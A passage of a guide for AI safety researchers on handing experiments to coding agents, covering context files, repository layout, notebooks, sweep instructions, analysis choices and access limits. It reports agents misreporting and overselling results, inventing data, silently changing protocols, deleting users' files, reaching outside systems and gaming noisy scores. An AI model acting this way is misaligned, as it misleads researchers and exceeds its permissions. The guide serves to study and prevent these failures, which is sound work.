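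*Inference after coding agents* (2026) comes closer to such a test. Agents analysed data from Card and Krueger's study of minimum wages and employment, and chose how to measure employment and set up the statistical model. They picked a given option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it produced the most significant result, which random slips wouldn't cause. However, the behaviour varied with the model and the context, and one test found no clear sign of it in Claude models. The data also come from economics, where published papers contain many examples of people doing the same.

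An agent can lean clearly towards good news even if it was never rewarded for good news. If it investigates disappointing results but accepts pleasing ones, it will remove the bugs that hurt its method and keep those that help. Accepting 100% accuracy at face value fits this explanation, and people do it too.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems often oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger tasks that are hard to check. One would expect this if training penalized only the problems graders could see. But larger tasks also give an agent more chances to make an honest mistake, and the essay relies on its author's experience.

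Some evidence suggests that agents can also correct themselves. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* covers 936 studies by agents on topics including interpretability and language model training. Agents often overstated null findings when the evaluation used only the text of a paper. But they commonly publicly retracted mistaken claims before publication, and in some groups they acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones.

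Having several agents repeat an experiment can reveal some causes of misreporting more easily than others. Random copying errors would usually make the agents' reports disagree, but a shared tendency to report good news, or a shared misreading of the task, could put the same error in every report and go unnoticed.

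## Preparing a research repository and its instructions for agents

Agents make many of their silent errors when nobody has told them what to do, for example when a grader's verdict is missing or a run takes too long. A research group can cover these cases in a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which agents read as standing instructions. In two trials, these files didn't measurably improve agents' success at software tasks, but neither trial tested the kind of rule a safety group most needs.

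### What an agent knows when a session starts

A new session starts with whatever the model learned in training, the tool maker's instructions, the context file and the task. The agent learns everything else by opening files. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026), Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md into a message before the task, with an order to follow it exactly. Codex does much the same with AGENTS.md, but in less emphatic wording. The project's code reaches the model only later, as the output of a file-reading tool.

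Tools also differ in which context files they load. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of the source code of eleven agent systems, reports that Mistral Vibe and OpenCode load a subfolder's context file only when the agent reads something in that subfolder. According to *agents*, a machine-learning researcher's working notes, Codex stops loading context files once their combined size reaches 32 kilobytes, unless the user raises the limit. A rule that applies to every experiment should therefore go in the top-level file.

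Context missing from the repository hurts research more than software development. This includes failed ideas and the intuitions that, according to Goodfire, collaborators develop over weeks of talking. Suppose a team tries a shorter grader prompt for the two-model comparison, finds that it scores polite refusals as compliance, and goes back to the long one. The repository then contains only the long prompt, so an agent might well shorten it again to save money.

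Goodfire's staff want agents to follow surprising leads and drop unproductive ones, but they find it difficult to write instructions that tell an agent how to balance exploring with staying on the question.

### Two trials of context files

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a small open model. The agents attempted 300 established tasks from popular Python projects and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had committed a context file. They worked with no context file, with one written by a language model, or, on the new tasks, with the developers' own file. An attempt succeeded if the code passed all the tests.

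| Context file | Tasks | Change in success rate | p-value | Extra steps per task | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 300 established | −0.5% | 0.87 | 2.5 | 20% |
| Written by a model | 138 new | −2% | 0.37 | 3.9 | 23% |
| Written by developers | 138 new | +2.4% | 0.21 | 3.3 | 19% |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the files had no effect. None of the changes in success is statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038).

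The agents mostly followed the instructions in the files, which explains part of the extra cost. They ran more tests, searched more and read more files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Repository overviews were less useful, since agents with a context file took no fewer steps to reach a file they needed to change.

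*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared coding agents given no context file, the full file in every session, or a set of topic pages they could open when needed. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, each three times per condition, which gave 288 usable runs. Claude Code succeeded in 53% of runs without context and in 56% with either the full file or the topic pages. Codex succeeded in 59% without context, 57% with the full file and 53% with the topic pages. Neither set of differences is significant.

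Khatri also read the near misses, in which the agent failed only a few tests. In one, the code needed to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri concludes that agents failed these tasks because they lacked skill, which a context file can't supply. But the study is too small to rule out a useful effect. According to Khatri's simulation, it would have failed to detect a true difference of 30 percentage points 43% of the time, and detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

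A context file can still save time. One of Khatri's three projects had a file warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per run without the file and 2.4 times with it, and its average time fell from 45 minutes to 34. This result covers only five tasks, Khatri found it after the fact, and Codex showed no such effect. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues that associated AGENTS.md files with 29% less running time and 17% fewer tokens. The evidence on running time and token use is therefore mixed.

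These results support some of the usual advice. The notes in *agents* recommend about 100 lines of firm rules and pointers to other documents, with no description of the folders, because the agent can see those for itself. Gloaguen and colleagues likewise suggest including only what the README doesn't cover. But the notes also have Codex write the first AGENTS.md, and some tools have a command for this, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues suggest omitting model-written files for now. Their advice may soon be outdated, because they tested models from 2025.

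### Why a bug-fixing benchmark misses what researchers want

Both trials measured whether the agent's code passed hidden tests. A rule such as "never substitute synthetic data" can't help an agent pass those tests, because an agent fixing a bug in a package manager has no data to invent. The rule would be worthwhile if it led agents to make up fewer results, even if they completed no more experiments. It might lower the completion rate, because an agent that stops and reports a missing dataset hasn't finished the experiment.

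Testing such a rule would take many runs. Suppose agents invent data in 4% of experiments and the rule halves this to 2%. A trial would need about 1,140 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Researchers could need far fewer runs if they blocked access to the data, so that every run put the agent in a situation where it might invent some.

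Until someone runs that trial, the best evidence is data on how well agents follow context files in general. Voria and colleagues collected 621 versions of context files and 6,541 commits that agents wrote under them. A language model wrote a small script for each instruction to check whether a commit followed it. Agents complied more often than not, but tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or never.

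Part of that split may come from small samples. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits. A quarter had only one, so the compliance rate for those could only be 0% or 100%. Even with three commits per instruction, an agent with a 70% chance of following each instruction on each commit would appear to follow 37% of them always or never (0.7³ + 0.3³).

Voria and colleagues could check only instructions that leave evidence in the files. Obeying "run the linter", for example, may leave no trace in the commit. About a quarter of the clear, actionable instructions could not be checked for this reason. In research, "use all 300 prompts" is easy to check from the output, but "read 20 replies before reporting" can be checked only from the transcript.

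### A context file for the two-model comparison

The context file below is for the running example. The right-hand column gives the evidence for each line.

| Line in the file | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Run experiments with `python run.py configs/NAME.yaml`. Test with `--smoke` first (one minute). A full run takes two hours. | Agents used uv when the file named it (Gloaguen and colleagues), and ran a slow test suite less often after a warning (Khatri). |
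| Never use synthetic or placeholder data. If data, model weights or an API are unavailable, stop and report it. | Goodfire and Qiu and colleagues saw agents invent results when something blocked them. |
| Save an unreadable verdict as `null`, never as 0, because a 0 counts as a refusal. Report the number of nulls for each model. | In the parsing example, zeros created a 5.4-point gap between two equally compliant models. |
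| Don't edit `graders/` or `prompts/` unless the task says so. Report suspected bugs. | Mehta's agents edited code that was already correct in 60% to 90% of runs. |
| Don't change the prompts, models or sampling settings to make a run finish. | In 6 of the 30 attempts that Yu and colleagues audited, the agent changed the protocol without saying so. |
| Compare the models prompt by prompt and give a 95% interval. | With 60 and 45 compliant replies, the unpaired formula can hide a real difference. |
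| Read `docs/decisions.md` before proposing an experiment. | The code doesn't show which ideas the team has abandoned. |

Only the first line is supported by evidence that such instructions change what agents do. Most of the others address documented errors, but nobody has measured whether a line in a context file prevents them. The synthetic-data rule is especially uncertain, because Qiu and colleagues' agent typed in results after being told not to. That line therefore also gives the agent an alternative. Offering a similar alternative greatly reduced wrong answers in the study of broken APIs.

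The line about unreadable verdicts includes its reason, which is unusual. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census of 22,854 popular repositories in which 74% of the directives to agents included no reason. A colleague who knows the reason can tell whether the rule still applies after the grader changes.

The file omits a tour of the folders because such tours didn't help in Gloaguen and colleagues' trial. It also leaves out which model the team expects to be safer, because an agent that knows the expected answer can more easily produce it when the real data is missing. The purpose of a particular run belongs in the instructions for that job.

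### When the file and the code disagree

Context files go out of date, and agents tend to follow them anyway. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another, such as printing messages instead of logging them. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project, and they followed the file in 90% of their choices.

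Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the context file and the code in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex rarely mentioned it, and in 20 of its 80 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Xu and Wu attribute this to developers training models to rank instructions above tool output, so that text on a web page can't take over the agent. The agent receives the context file as an instruction and the code as tool output, so it gives even an outdated file priority over the code.

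They then told the agent, in one sentence added to the user's instruction file, to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4% to 91%, and the tests passed in every run.

A safety group shouldn't copy that sentence unchanged. In all 40 projects the file was wrong and the code was right, but in research the code is often wrong. Suppose the context file requires `null` for unreadable verdicts, but an old script still saves 0. An agent told to follow the code would keep the zeros. The group could limit the sentence to style and structure, and add that the file takes priority on data, grading and statistics. Xu and Wu didn't test this split, but their explanation suggests it would work, since both parts would reach the model as instructions.

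The agent should report the conflict in either case, because somebody has to correct the file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring and maintaining context files like any other configuration. A research group could, for example, update the file in the same commit that changes the grader it describes.

### Layout of the repository

Some rules work better as code than as instructions. If `run.py` refuses to write into a folder that already exists, no agent can overwrite old results by rerunning it. If the agent's account can't write to `graders/`, it can't change the grader while fixing an unrelated crash. *agents* likewise recommends hard constraints over guidelines, with fast automatic checks that alert the agent when it breaks one.

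The notes also describe a layout that suits the running example. Each experiment starts with a single command and reads its settings from a file. Each run gets its own folder, which records the full settings, the exact command, the package versions, the metrics and the commit (the saved version of the code). The folder also records whether the code had changed since that commit, which matters because agents often run code before committing it.

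For the two-model comparison, the folder should also contain all 600 raw replies, stored separately from the scores. If the team changes the grader, it can rescore the old replies without paying for new ones and save the new scores under the new grader's version. That would prevent an agent from averaging scores from two grader versions. Clear labels such as `model_a/compliance_rate` may also help agents avoid quoting the wrong number.

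Reference results need more protection because later experiments depend on them. In the notes' design, only one command can replace a baseline. It requires a reason and logs the old value, the new value and the run's identifier. An agent can still run this command when it shouldn't, but the log will record the change.

A smoke test is a very small run that checks whether everything works together. According to the notes, it should be a training run that finishes in under 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. For the running example, five well-chosen prompts per model would be enough, including one whose reply gets cut off, one that gets an empty reply and one with a separate context field. Five ordinary prompts would probably miss the errors that matter. The output should go to its own folder so that nobody includes it in the analysis by accident.

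Wei, a machine-learning researcher who wrote a tutorial on coding agents, argues that people need this order more than agents do, because Claude can find its way around a messy codebase that the codebase's owner can't follow. He suggests two simple structures, dataclasses and abstract classes. A dataclass is a fixed list of named settings. If an agent writes `temprature` when it creates one, Python raises an error, whereas a looser format might ignore the misspelled setting and use the default. An abstract class specifies which functions every version of a component must have. If both models in the comparison follow the same abstract class, the same code can run both.

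Goodfire similarly thinks that agents do best with clear, well-documented code, which teams should write anyway. None of these sources has tested whether a tidier layout reduces errors in experiments. For a 50-line notebook written to answer one question, most of this work would be wasted.

### Live notebooks and Seer

Goodfire says its biggest lesson from working with research agents is to give them a live notebook. A notebook is a document made of short blocks of code, called cells, with the output of each cell below it. In a live notebook, the agent can run the cells itself and see the resulting text, errors and images. Many tools let an agent edit a notebook but require a person to run it, which is why haewonc had to copy outputs back to Claude Code.

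The main advantage of a notebook is speed, because it keeps loaded models in memory, whereas a script starts from scratch on every run. If a model takes five minutes to load and the agent needs eight attempts to get an analysis right, loading takes 40 minutes in total with a script but only five in a notebook, where the agent reruns just the cell that failed.

Goodfire's staff also found that agents working with scripts tend to create new files rather than edit old ones, leaving behind scattered image files and scripts with names like `run_analysis_new.py` and `run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py`. A notebook keeps the code, results and notes for one experiment in a single file, and Goodfire's agent names each notebook with the time and a short description. This makes the work easier to review, and Goodfire considers review the main bottleneck. A notebook tool needs its own permission checks,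 because an agent can use it to run arbitrary code.

The argument is based on Goodfire's experience in 2025 and includes no measured comparison. Goodfire now sells a research agent called Silico for $1,000 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

Notebooks can also cause silent errors, because a variable stays in memory after the agent changes the cell that created it. If an agent edits the cell that loads the scores but doesn't rerun it, the next plot will still show the old scores. A group can catch this by restarting the notebook and running every cell in order before anyone uses a result. The two-model comparison gains less from a notebook, because both models run behind an API and there is nothing to load. A script is better for making the 600 calls, and a notebook is better for exploring the saved replies.

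Seer is an open-source library that sets up notebooks like this for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. According to its Manifund funding page, the aim is to reduce the gap between having a hypothesis and testing it. The researcher lists the GPU, models, packages and code repositories in a short Python file. Seer then starts a matching sandbox, an isolated environment on a rented machine, and connects an agent such as Claude Code to a notebook in it. A typical experiment takes 10 to 60 minutes on a GPU that costs about $1 to $2 an hour, not counting the agent's model calls.

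In one of Seer's examples, the agent investigates a model that researchers have trained to secretly assume the user is female. Seer loads two small tools into the notebook, one that extracts the model's internal activations and another that adds a chosen vector to them while the model writes. The agent can compare the activations for two texts, take the difference as a vector and test whether adding it changes the model's replies. Seer can also hide the model's name, which here includes "user-female" and would give away the answer.

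For more controlled experiments, Seer can restrict an agent to functions that the researcher has written. For example, the agent can request a text's activations but cannot run other code on the GPU machine. Seer can also save the state of a full sandbox and start new ones from it, so three agents replicating an experiment begin with identical files and packages.

A group that adopts Seer may have to maintain it themselves, because its code was last changed on 8 February 2026, according to *ajobi-uhc/seer*, a listing of the project.

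### Guides to safety packages

Many safety experiments use specialized libraries, such as TransformerLens and NNsight for looking inside models. These two are built on PyTorch, a general machine-learning library, but have far fewer users, so a coding agent has probably seen much less code that uses them. This makes the agent more likely to invent a function or misunderstand how the whole library works.

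A package guide is a document that explains a library to agents. Seer publishes one as a single text file with the main concepts, tables of settings and complete examples. It also includes rules that are hard to guess. For example, a function that the agent calls remotely must convert its tensors (arrays of numbers) to plain lists before returning them, and models should load once at the top of the file, outside the functions.

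A group can write its own guide by having an agent attempt a few real tasks with the package and record each mistake and the code that worked. Someone then tests the guide by giving it to a fresh agent with a new task. If the second agent repeats a mistake, the guide needs revision. The guide should also name the package version, because old examples may not run on a newer release.

The null results on context files may not apply to package guides. Gloaguen and colleagues tested only Python projects, and suggest that models already knew enough about the usual tools for the files to add little. They propose testing less common languages and tools, where a file might help more. A long guide in the context file would take up space in every session, so the file should only link to it.

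### Memory across sessions

Even if saved files can't give an agent a collaborator's long-term memory, they can at least stop it from repeating a failed experiment.

The most useful file for research is probably a decision log. In the example of the shorter grader prompt, an entry might read:

> On 12 March, we tried a shorter grader prompt (run 0312-a). It scored 14 of 40 polite refusals as compliance. Maria read all 40 replies. The shorter prompt should not be retried with this grader model.

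The next agent learns what the team tried, why they stopped, and when the conclusion might no longer hold. It can also open the run and check.

Agents can write such notes themselves. In *agents*, the author has Codex save notes and helper scripts to a folder as it works, with an index that AGENTS.md points to. After a task, the author also asks Codex what went wrong and has it improve the documentation. The notes seem to stabilize after a few sessions in a new part of the code. The author has never read them and values them only for their effect on Codex's performance.

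Letting agents write notes for later agents seems reasonable for things like how to start a server, but it is risky for research findings. Suppose an agent runs a buggy sweep and writes "prompt wording has no effect on compliance". Later agents may treat this as settled and never retest it, and nothing in the code will show that it is wrong. Each finding in the log should therefore link to a run and be marked as checked or unchecked by a person. Agents' unchecked conclusions could go in a separate file, with a line in the context file telling later agents to treat them as guesses.

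## Handing over sweeps, data analysis and plots

A context file contains the rules for every job in a repository. Each job also needs its own instructions that state the question, the budget and when the agent should stop. These instructions are easiest to write when a person has already decided on the question and the method, so that the agent doesn't choose its own experiments.

Even a well-specified data analysis leaves many choices to the agent. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents three fixed datasets, each with a hypothesis and a definition of the quantity to estimate. Across 4,946 runs with four models from 2025, the agents often reached opposite conclusions about the same hypothesis.

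### One sweep from start to finish

Suppose the team now wants to compare three models, an old chatbot and two candidates to replace it, under four different system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). Replies vary from run to run, so the team runs each combination with five random seeds, for a total of 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 runs. Each run sends the 300 harmful requests to one model and grades the replies. At $4 and 30 minutes per run, with four runs at a time, the sweep costs $240 and takes 7.5 hours.

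The researcher's instructions might look like this:

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Question | Does either candidate comply with fewer harmful requests than the old model? |
| Runs | Run the 60 combinations in `sweep.yaml`. Finish all 12 for one seed before starting the next. Don't change the models, prompts or sampling settings. |
| Pilot | Run each model once, then wait for approval. |
| Failures | Retry connection errors up to three times. Save a blocked reply as `blocked` and an unreadable verdict as `null`, and don't retry either. |
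| Stop | Stop at $300, after three failed runs in a row, or when more than 2% of a run's verdicts are null. |
| Analysis | For each request, average the scores over system prompts and seeds, then subtract the old model's average from the candidate's. Give the mean difference and its 95% interval over the 300 requests. Count blocked replies as refusals and report nulls separately. |
| Save | Save every reply, verdict and retry, and the script behind each number and figure. |
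| Report | List the runs planned and finished, every departure from these instructions, the two differences and one plot. |

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) includes a template with many of these items. Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data. The template also covers the full text of every prompt, including the grader's, and the exact model versions and date of access, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. A team that doesn't want to publish its plan can still create a dated record by committing the plan to the repository before the launch.

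If the grader scores polite refusals as compliance and nobody notices until the end of the sweep, the team wastes $240 and 7.5 hours. A one-run pilot reveals the problem after $4 and half an hour. If the grader works, the pilot can count as one of the 60 runs. The other 59 still take 7.5 hours, so the pilot adds only half an hour plus the time to read it. The team wastes less if it has kept the raw replies and only needs to regrade them. For example, if grading makes up a third of the cost, a wrong grader wastes about $80.

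A pilot with one model can easily miss a fault that mostly affects another. In the earlier parsing example, 2% of the verdicts on model A's replies were unreadable, compared with 20% on model B's. Someone who checks 20 random verdicts on each model's replies has a 33% chance of seeing an unreadable one for model A (1 − 0.98^20) and a 99% chance for model B. The instructions therefore specify one run per model. The three runs cost $12 in total and still take only half an hour because they run in parallel.

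The researcher then reads some replies from each model alongside the grader's verdicts. If they then change the grader, they need to regrade the pilot replies before counting them towards the 60 runs. Vaccaro wants researchers to disclose such changes. It isn't wrong to try fifteen prompts before settling on one, but the researcher may have picked that one because it gave the expected result.

After approval, a script should start the remaining 57 runs and enforce the stop conditions. *Agentic Coding Ascension Notes*, an undated account by a machine-learning researcher, warns that agents are worse than people expect at repeating a task for every item on a list, and recommends using code for this where possible. The notes also suggest having a long job call the agent back when it ends, so the agent doesn't have to monitor it.

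Agents often don't save their analysis code. According to *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a computer scientist's undated account of working mainly with Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code almost never kept the code behind a table unless asked. A written description of the analysis isn't enough to reproduce the results reliably. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code and Codex tried to reproduce 72 published coefficients. Both matched all 72 when they had the original code, but matched about 1% or fewer exactly when they had only a description of the methods. From the description, Claude Code still got the sign and significance right for 69% and Codex for 78%.

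The report should compare what the agent planned with what it did, because the two can differ a lot. When Alizadeh and colleagues had agents test a hypothesis from scratch, Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run, although its plans implied about 20. Codex matched its plans on average, but the number of models in individual runs ranged from 2 to 58.

### Decisions during the sweep

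Retries can change what a safety experiment measures. Many providers put a filter in front of their models, and a script may receive a blocked request as an ordinary error. Suppose the filter blocks a certain request half the time, at random, and the model complies whenever the request gets through. With one attempt, the compliance rate is 50%. If the agent's script makes up to three attempts, the rate is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The researcher has to decide whether the experiment is about a user who tries once or an attacker who keeps trying.

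Agents may also rerun a seed because its result looks odd, or leave out a run that crashed. Vaccaro warns that researchers can rerun and filter outputs until they match expectations, and that the paper often doesn't show this. A fixed list of seeds and a log of every run that started make these reruns and omissions visible.

The order of the runs matters if the sweep ends early. An agent might well finish one model before starting the next. If the sweep then stops after 50 runs, the third model has only 10 of its 20 runs, probably with none for some system prompts. If the agent followed the order in the instructions, the team would have four complete seeds for all 12 combinations, plus two extra runs.

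Vaccaro simulated how much such settings can matter, using anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number mentioned earlier. Across 2,430 combinations of model, system prompt, question and other settings, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could truthfully report that three models all show anchoring after picking them from a much larger set of mostly different results. Researchers therefore need to choose the settings in a sweep for reasons that don't depend on the outcome.

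### Decisions during the analysis

One of the datasets Bertran and colleagues used came from METR's first trial of AI coding tools. Their agents handled zeros in different ways, adjusted for different variables and used different statistical models. A separate AI auditor rejected about a third of all the runs, but the remaining runs still gave conflicting results.

Sometimes a single choice causes most of the disagreement between analyses. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude Code agents answer six questions about trading in one large investment fund. On the yearly change in trading volume, the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variance, and among agents that made the same choice, that range was at most 0.25 points. For three of the other questions,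 though, the most important choice explained only about 14% to 21% of the variance, so settling one choice won't always be enough.

Gao and Xiao also found that Opus agents consistently favored different measures from Sonnet agents. A team that switches coding models halfway through a project could therefore get a different analysis from the same loose instructions.

In the 60-run sweep, the choice with the largest effect may be how to combine results from the four system prompts. Suppose one candidate complies with 5% of requests under three of them and 45% under the fourth, while the other complies with 18% under all four. The first has a lower average (15%) but a higher maximum (45%). The average suits a question about ordinary use, but the maximum is more relevant if attackers can look for the weakest system prompt.

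A little evidence suggests that written methods help. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team that had studied whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The agents could deviate where they saw a reason, but their estimates stayed close to the team's. The test covered only one method on a well-known dataset, and the agents may have seen the published result in training.

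The instructions should also include a rule for drawing a conclusion from the estimate. Alizadeh and colleagues had agents test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, with 20 runs per agent and condition. Under neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded in 2 of 20 runs that the data supported the hypothesis. When instructed to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18 of 20, though its estimates hardly changed. Codex's count rose only from 3 to 5. Claude Code rarely loosened a rule it had stated. More often it didn't use one, and the number of its conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from 10 to 2. Alizadeh and colleagues didn't test whether a rule supplied by the researcher would have prevented this, but such a rule would at least make a departure easy to see.

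Few researchers would ask for a particular result so openly, but they might mention what they expect. In the same study, agents' results did not clearly change when they were told that the researcher believed the hypothesis, and Bertran and colleagues found only modest shifts. But *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents with opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions on questions in political science, public health, psychology and biology. As with the context file, it is safer to leave the expected answer out.

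Some analysis requires reading each item, such as sorting 100 refusals by the reason the model gave. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* reports that Claude Code inspected one or two items carefully and then wrote a script to compare the rest, while Codex kept reporting that it was running out of time. The same source suggests giving the agent about five items per conversation, so the 100 refusals would take about 20 short conversations.

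### Decisions in plots

An agent that draws a plot also decides what the reader will compare. *Code research projects with async coding agents like Claude Code and Codex* (Willison, 2025) describes a one-paragraph prompt for a speed comparison between a Markdown library and its competitors, "including generating some charts". Claude Code chose the six competitors. One of its charts showed how many times longer each library took than the fastest one on a large document, and the slowest took 52 times as long. The chart is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the slowest library takes a tenth of a second or a minute.

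A ratio can mislead in the same way in a safety experiment. If one model complies with 0.2% of requests and another with 1%, a chart of ratios shows a fivefold difference, while a chart of rates shows a difference of 0.8 percentage points. With 300 requests, those rates correspond to less than one compliant reply from the first model and three from the second.

For the sweep, the researcher could ask for compliance rates on an axis that starts at zero, with a separate position for each of the 12 combinations and a dot for each seed, so that a missing run leaves a visible gap. The instructions should also define the error bars. The agent can draft this plot from the pilot, when nine of the 12 positions are empty, so the researcher can correct the design before seeing most of the results. The agent can choose the colours, fonts and label positions.

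### When a null result is an acceptable end

If the planned analysis finds no difference, an agent may keep trying other analyses until one does, or it may report "no difference" when the data are too noisy to tell. The instructions can prevent some of this by listing the acceptable endings. Suppose the researcher decides that a difference of less than 3 percentage points doesn't matter:

| Result | What the agent should do |
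|---|---|
| The whole 95% interval lies between −3 and +3 points | Report that there is no difference large enough to matter, and stop. |
| The interval excludes zero and extends beyond 3 points | Report a difference, and stop. |
| The interval includes zero and extends beyond 3 points | Report that the result is inconclusive. Don't try other analyses. |
| Some runs are missing | Report what failed, without a conclusion. |

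The researcher should also check beforehand that the experiment can produce a null result. In the first two-model comparison, the models' scores differed on 39 of the 300 requests, so the interval is about 4 points either way. Even a measured difference of zero would be inconclusive, and the team would need about 555 requests to narrow the interval to 3 points either way. The sweep's interval should be narrower because it averages each request over several seeds and system prompts. The pilot gives a rough, cautious estimate of the interval's width before the team has spent more than $12.

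An agent's failure to get something working is not a null result because, as Willison notes, agents can show that something is possible but can't prove that it is impossible. He once asked Claude Code to make a library containing C code run in a version of Python for web browsers. It stopped halfway because compiling would take too long. Willison told it to continue, and it ran into a second obstacle, then succeeded after one more suggestion from him. If he had accepted the first report, he would have wrongly concluded that the library couldn't run there.

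### Limits on access

Instructions can't guarantee that an agent stays within its budget or doesn't alter the data, so the agent should have its own user account and an API key that works only for this job, with a spending cap set at the provider. The sweep costs $32 an hour, so a bug that kept restarting finished runs from Friday evening to Monday morning could cost about $2,000. A $300 cap would end the job after 75 runs.

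Gao and Xiao ran each agent in an isolated container, where it could read the raw data but not change it. In trial runs without this isolation, agents found and copied other agents' outputs, which would defeat the purpose of having three agents replicate the same experiment.

Coding tools have some built-in limits. According to OpenAI's description of GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex runs in a container without network access in the cloud, and in a sandbox on the user's machine. It asks before editing files outside the project folder or running a command that needs the network, and has a read-only mode, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Users can turn off most of this protection by granting full access.

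Some users lost files this way in July 2026. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that GPT-5.6 had deleted files in a handful of reported cases, mostly with full access on and both the sandbox and automatic review off. The model was trying to set up a temporary folder by changing `HOME`, the variable that stores the path to the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI considers such deletions unacceptable even in unprotected mode and is adding safeguards.

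According to Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*, one user reported losing nearly all the files on his Mac, and another reported losing a production database. A sandbox that contains only a copy of the project would have protected the first user's files. It might not protect a database on another machine if the agent has a password for it, and that risk is a good reason to give the agent a separate account. Mediafax also reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, were more common with GPT-5.6 than with GPT-5.5, so a newer model is no reason to relax the limits.

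It is harder to decide how much network access to give the agent. Willison gives his research agents full access, but only in a separate repository with nothing secret in it. A safety sweep needs an API key, and the agent may read jailbreak prompts, which people write to make models ignore their instructions. It therefore makes more sense to limit connections to the model providers and the few other services the job needs.

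OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents in their own evaluations had reached other organizations' systems. Even a well-funded team should therefore test the limits it places on an agent before launching a job.

### Running several sessions at once

Isolation also makes it easier to run several agents, because nobody has to watch each one. *Agentic Coding Ascension Notes* describes a setup with 13 agents open at the time of writing, each in its own terminal pane. The agents worked on a separate machine, in separate copies of the repository, and the writer reviewed their changes as pull requests. The notes describe two ways to deal with agents' mistakes: watching closely, or arranging things so that it doesn't matter what the agents do until they finish. The writer found the second more productive because it allows more agents at once. The writer also opens a new agent for each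 side idea and leaves the current one alone.

*Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* also describes running agents in several terminal tabs, but with much closer supervision. Claude Code kept using crude text patterns where the task needed a proper parser, so the writer stopped it whenever a pattern appeared and inspected the code. Nobody could supervise 13 agents that closely. In November 2025, Willison was starting two or three research jobs a day and checking back about ten minutes later. The jobs took little of his time, partly because he didn't review the reports in detail. He called the results "slop" and kept them apart from his other work.

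None of these three accounts comes from safety research. The METR technical staff in the transcript study do work that is closer to it, and all but one of them averaged fewer than two agents at a time, so running thirteen at once is probably far from typical.

The accounts also don't measure how much time switching between sessions takes, but a rough calculation shows that it depends on how often each session needs attention. Suppose it takes five minutes to remember what a session was doing and answer its question. If six sessions each need attention every 30 minutes, the researcher has to switch 12 times an hour, which takes the full hour. If each session can work for 90 minutes before it needs attention, the researcher switches four times an hour, which takes 20 minutes. The 60-run sweep should need the researcher only twice in about eight hours, to approve the pilot and to read the report.

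## Long unattended runs in which agents choose the experiments

In a long unattended run, the researcher supplies a task and a way to score attempts, and the agents decide what to try, whereas in the 60-run sweep the researcher chose every experiment and the agent only carried them out. The agents propose a change, run it, keep it if the score improves, and repeat this for hours or days. Safety researchers have found good training methods this way, but they have also watched agents spend most of a run resubmitting the same work to get a higher score by chance.

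### The simplest version

Karpathy's autoresearch, a small public project from 2026, has an agent improve the code that trains a small language model. The project has three main files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and nobody edits it during the run. The second contains the model and training code, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain-English instructions, which the person edits.

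According to Data Science Dojo, the agent reads the instructions and all 630 lines of training code, decides on a change and makes it. It then trains the model for five minutes and reads the validation loss and peak memory use from the log. If the loss fell, the agent saves the change as the new starting point. Otherwise it restores the old code.

The validation loss here is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't trained on. Lower is better. The measure doesn't depend on vocabulary size, so the agent can change the vocabulary and still compare scores.

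Five-minute runs allow up to 96 attempts in an eight-hour night. The time limit also makes attempts comparable, but a change that helps only in longer training would look useless, and the agent would discard it.

### How luck raises the best score

Keeping the best result works less well when scores are noisy. Suppose a team wants a model to refuse more harmful requests, and the model's true refusal rate is 70%. Its replies vary, so the measured rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across evaluations. An agent submits this same model repeatedly, and a leaderboard keeps the highest score.

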